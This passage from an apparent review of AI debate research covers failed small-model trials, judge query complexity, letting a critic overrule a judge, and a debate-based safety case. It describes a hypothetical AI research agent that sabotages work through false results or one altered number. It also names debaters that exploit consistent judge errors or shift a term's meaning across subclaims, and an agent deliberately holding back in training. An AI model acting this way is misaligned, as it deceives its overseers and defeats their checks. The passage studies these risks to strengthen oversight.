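In one debate between three-billion-parameter models, the first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the next had no direct connection to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 50% at every level, even though it had access to the passage. These failures reinforce each other, since a judge can't give a useful ruling on a subclaim that has little to do with the question.

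Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the game's incentives and what reinforcement learning can teach, and say, on thin evidence, that the failures are not just a matter of scale. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters, but these are still small, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 rounds of training. They themselves list model size and computing power among the likely causes. The debates were also shallow, and the researchers didn't measure obfuscation, so the trial didn't test the problem the protocol was meant to solve. They say their results don't refute the protocol. The trial does show that small models can fail well before the theory's guarantees become relevant, because they can't produce sensible subclaims.

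### Twenty questions about a million bits

Because a judge's time is limited, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. They count the bits (ones and zeros) the judge reads from the input and the debaters' statements, and call the smallest sufficient number the debate query complexity.

Their method is a form of cross-examination. They represent the task as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. The generator writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names a gate whose output it disputes. The judge reads the critic's choice and then three more bits, which are the gate's two inputs and its claimed output. A number that picks out one gate among s takes log₂ s bits, so the total is

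log₂ s + 3

If debate can solve a problem efficiently at all, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If every bit of the input matters to the answer, no protocol can do fundamentally better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the requirement at around 20 bits for an input of a million bits. A circuit of a million gates takes about 23 bits, and a circuit whose size is the cube of that input's length would take only about 63.

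These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge that never makes a mistake. Nearly all the bits the judge reads only identify which gate to check. The judge then makes a single judgment, on whether that gate's disputed output follows from its two inputs, and a mistake there usually reverses the verdict. A judge with a 5% chance of a random error in that judgment would therefore be wrong about 5% of the time, whether the circuit had a thousand gates or a billion.

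Larger tasks are more dangerous when the judge's errors are consistent. A logic gate is trivial to check, but the corresponding step in a debate about a research plan would be a question that people can get wrong. If the judge is reliably wrong on one such question in a million, a task with a million steps will on average contain about one that it gets wrong. The critic needs only one, and because it chooses which question the judge decides, the judge's low error rate offers little protection.

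However, developers can use the time saved to get better answers. If each debate needs a human answer to only one question, a developer can give that question to several experts with the right tools, although any mistakes the experts share would remain.

### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Irving addresses consistent human error in a 2025 post for the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions and that nobody knows which ones. He proposes letting the critic overrule the judge. Before the debate, the critic chooses a rule that picks out at most a share ε of all questions, and it may replace the judge's answer to any of those questions with whatever it likes.

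A generator that wins under these conditions has an argument that would hold despite the worst possible errors on any such set of questions. Irving says that, if both sides have unlimited computing power, the generator can win exactly when such an argument exists. He is less sure what happens with realistic limits on the debaters.

The drawback is again false rejections. In a reply to the post, a reader imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program will ever stop running. The questions relevant to that program may be a tiny fraction of all possible questions about programs. If the critic chooses its rule after seeing the topic, it can use its whole allowance on those questions and defeat a correct generator.

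The share ε also depends on which questions are counted. A judge may be wrong on only 1% of the questions that people normally face, but trained debaters may steer nearly every dispute towards that 1%. Irving therefore distinguishes ordinary questions from those that reach the judge once the debaters have learned to play well. Developers can observe these later questions by running debates, but they still have to assume that the judge's error rate on them is low. That is less plausible than assuming a low error rate on ordinary questions, because training pushes debaters towards whatever fools the judge.

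A rule that covers every possible question would be too large to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic before the debate and asking the copy, one question at a time, whether it would overrule the judge. Resetting the copy after each question keeps its answers consistent. Developers can test it on a random sample of questions to check that it overrules no more than the permitted share. However, the copy has to predict much of the debate, and Irving doesn't know how to build up the rule gradually instead.

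It is also unclear how to choose ε when many questions have no known answers. One reply suggests comparing ordinary judgments with those of larger expert teams that take more time. As an alternative, it suggests raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it a little. That would measure how much overruling developers can allow before progress stops, which may differ from the judge's actual error rate.

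### An error rate for a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, ask what developers would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. It rests on four claims:

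1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, so that neither side could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. With continued training during use, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher limit, ε.
4. An agent with an error rate of at most ε can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

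In this argument, ε is the share of the agent's own answers that are wrong, whereas Irving's ε is the share of questions that people get wrong.

The judge's errors affect the second claim. Buhl and colleagues worry only about consistent errors because they expect random ones to cancel out over training, which is somewhat optimistic for short runs. In their sketch, a simulated judge stands in for people, so developers would have to limit consistent errors both in people's judgments and in the simulation's predictions of those judgments. Trial debates on questions with known answers could help measure the people's errors. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts of the case to secure.

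A debate can also mislead a judge that makes no mistake on the claim it sees. Buhl and colleagues point out that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims. For example, "the drug works" might mean that it lowers blood pressure in one subclaim and that it saves lives in another. Each subclaim could be true under its own definition while the conclusion was false, and a judge that sees only one subclaim can't notice the inconsistency. Some forms of cross-examination catch such inconsistencies, but prover-estimator debate doesn't.

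The fourth claim limits where the argument applies. If an agent takes 10,000 actions in one run and ε is 0.1%, it would make about ten bad choices on average. Buhl and colleagues don't know which ones the judge would miss, so they assume that each does as much damage as possible. If serious sabotage takes 50 bad actions, an average of ten leaves a wide margin, provided the agent can't concentrate its errors in one run. The same error rate would give no reassurance if a single action could cause a disaster.

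Their setting is therefore one where single errors are tolerable. The agent works in an offline data centre for a limited time, such as 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre so that errors can't build up across runs. They also put the paper through several debates and use it only if it passes every one. This filters out random errors well, but a false claim that exploits a consistent error could pass every debate.

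Continued training also works only when single errors are tolerable, because it corrects the agent after a mistake. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody could yet make a strong case of this kind, even for their restricted setting. Among other gaps, they had no reliable way to show that the agent wasn't deliberately holding back during training.

One suggestion for higher-stakes settings is that people may be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, so the remaining mistakes would be mostly harmless. This is plausible for errors that look alarming, but less so for sabotage, where the damage may depend on a small detail that looks the same as an ordinary slip, such as one altered number in a data set.
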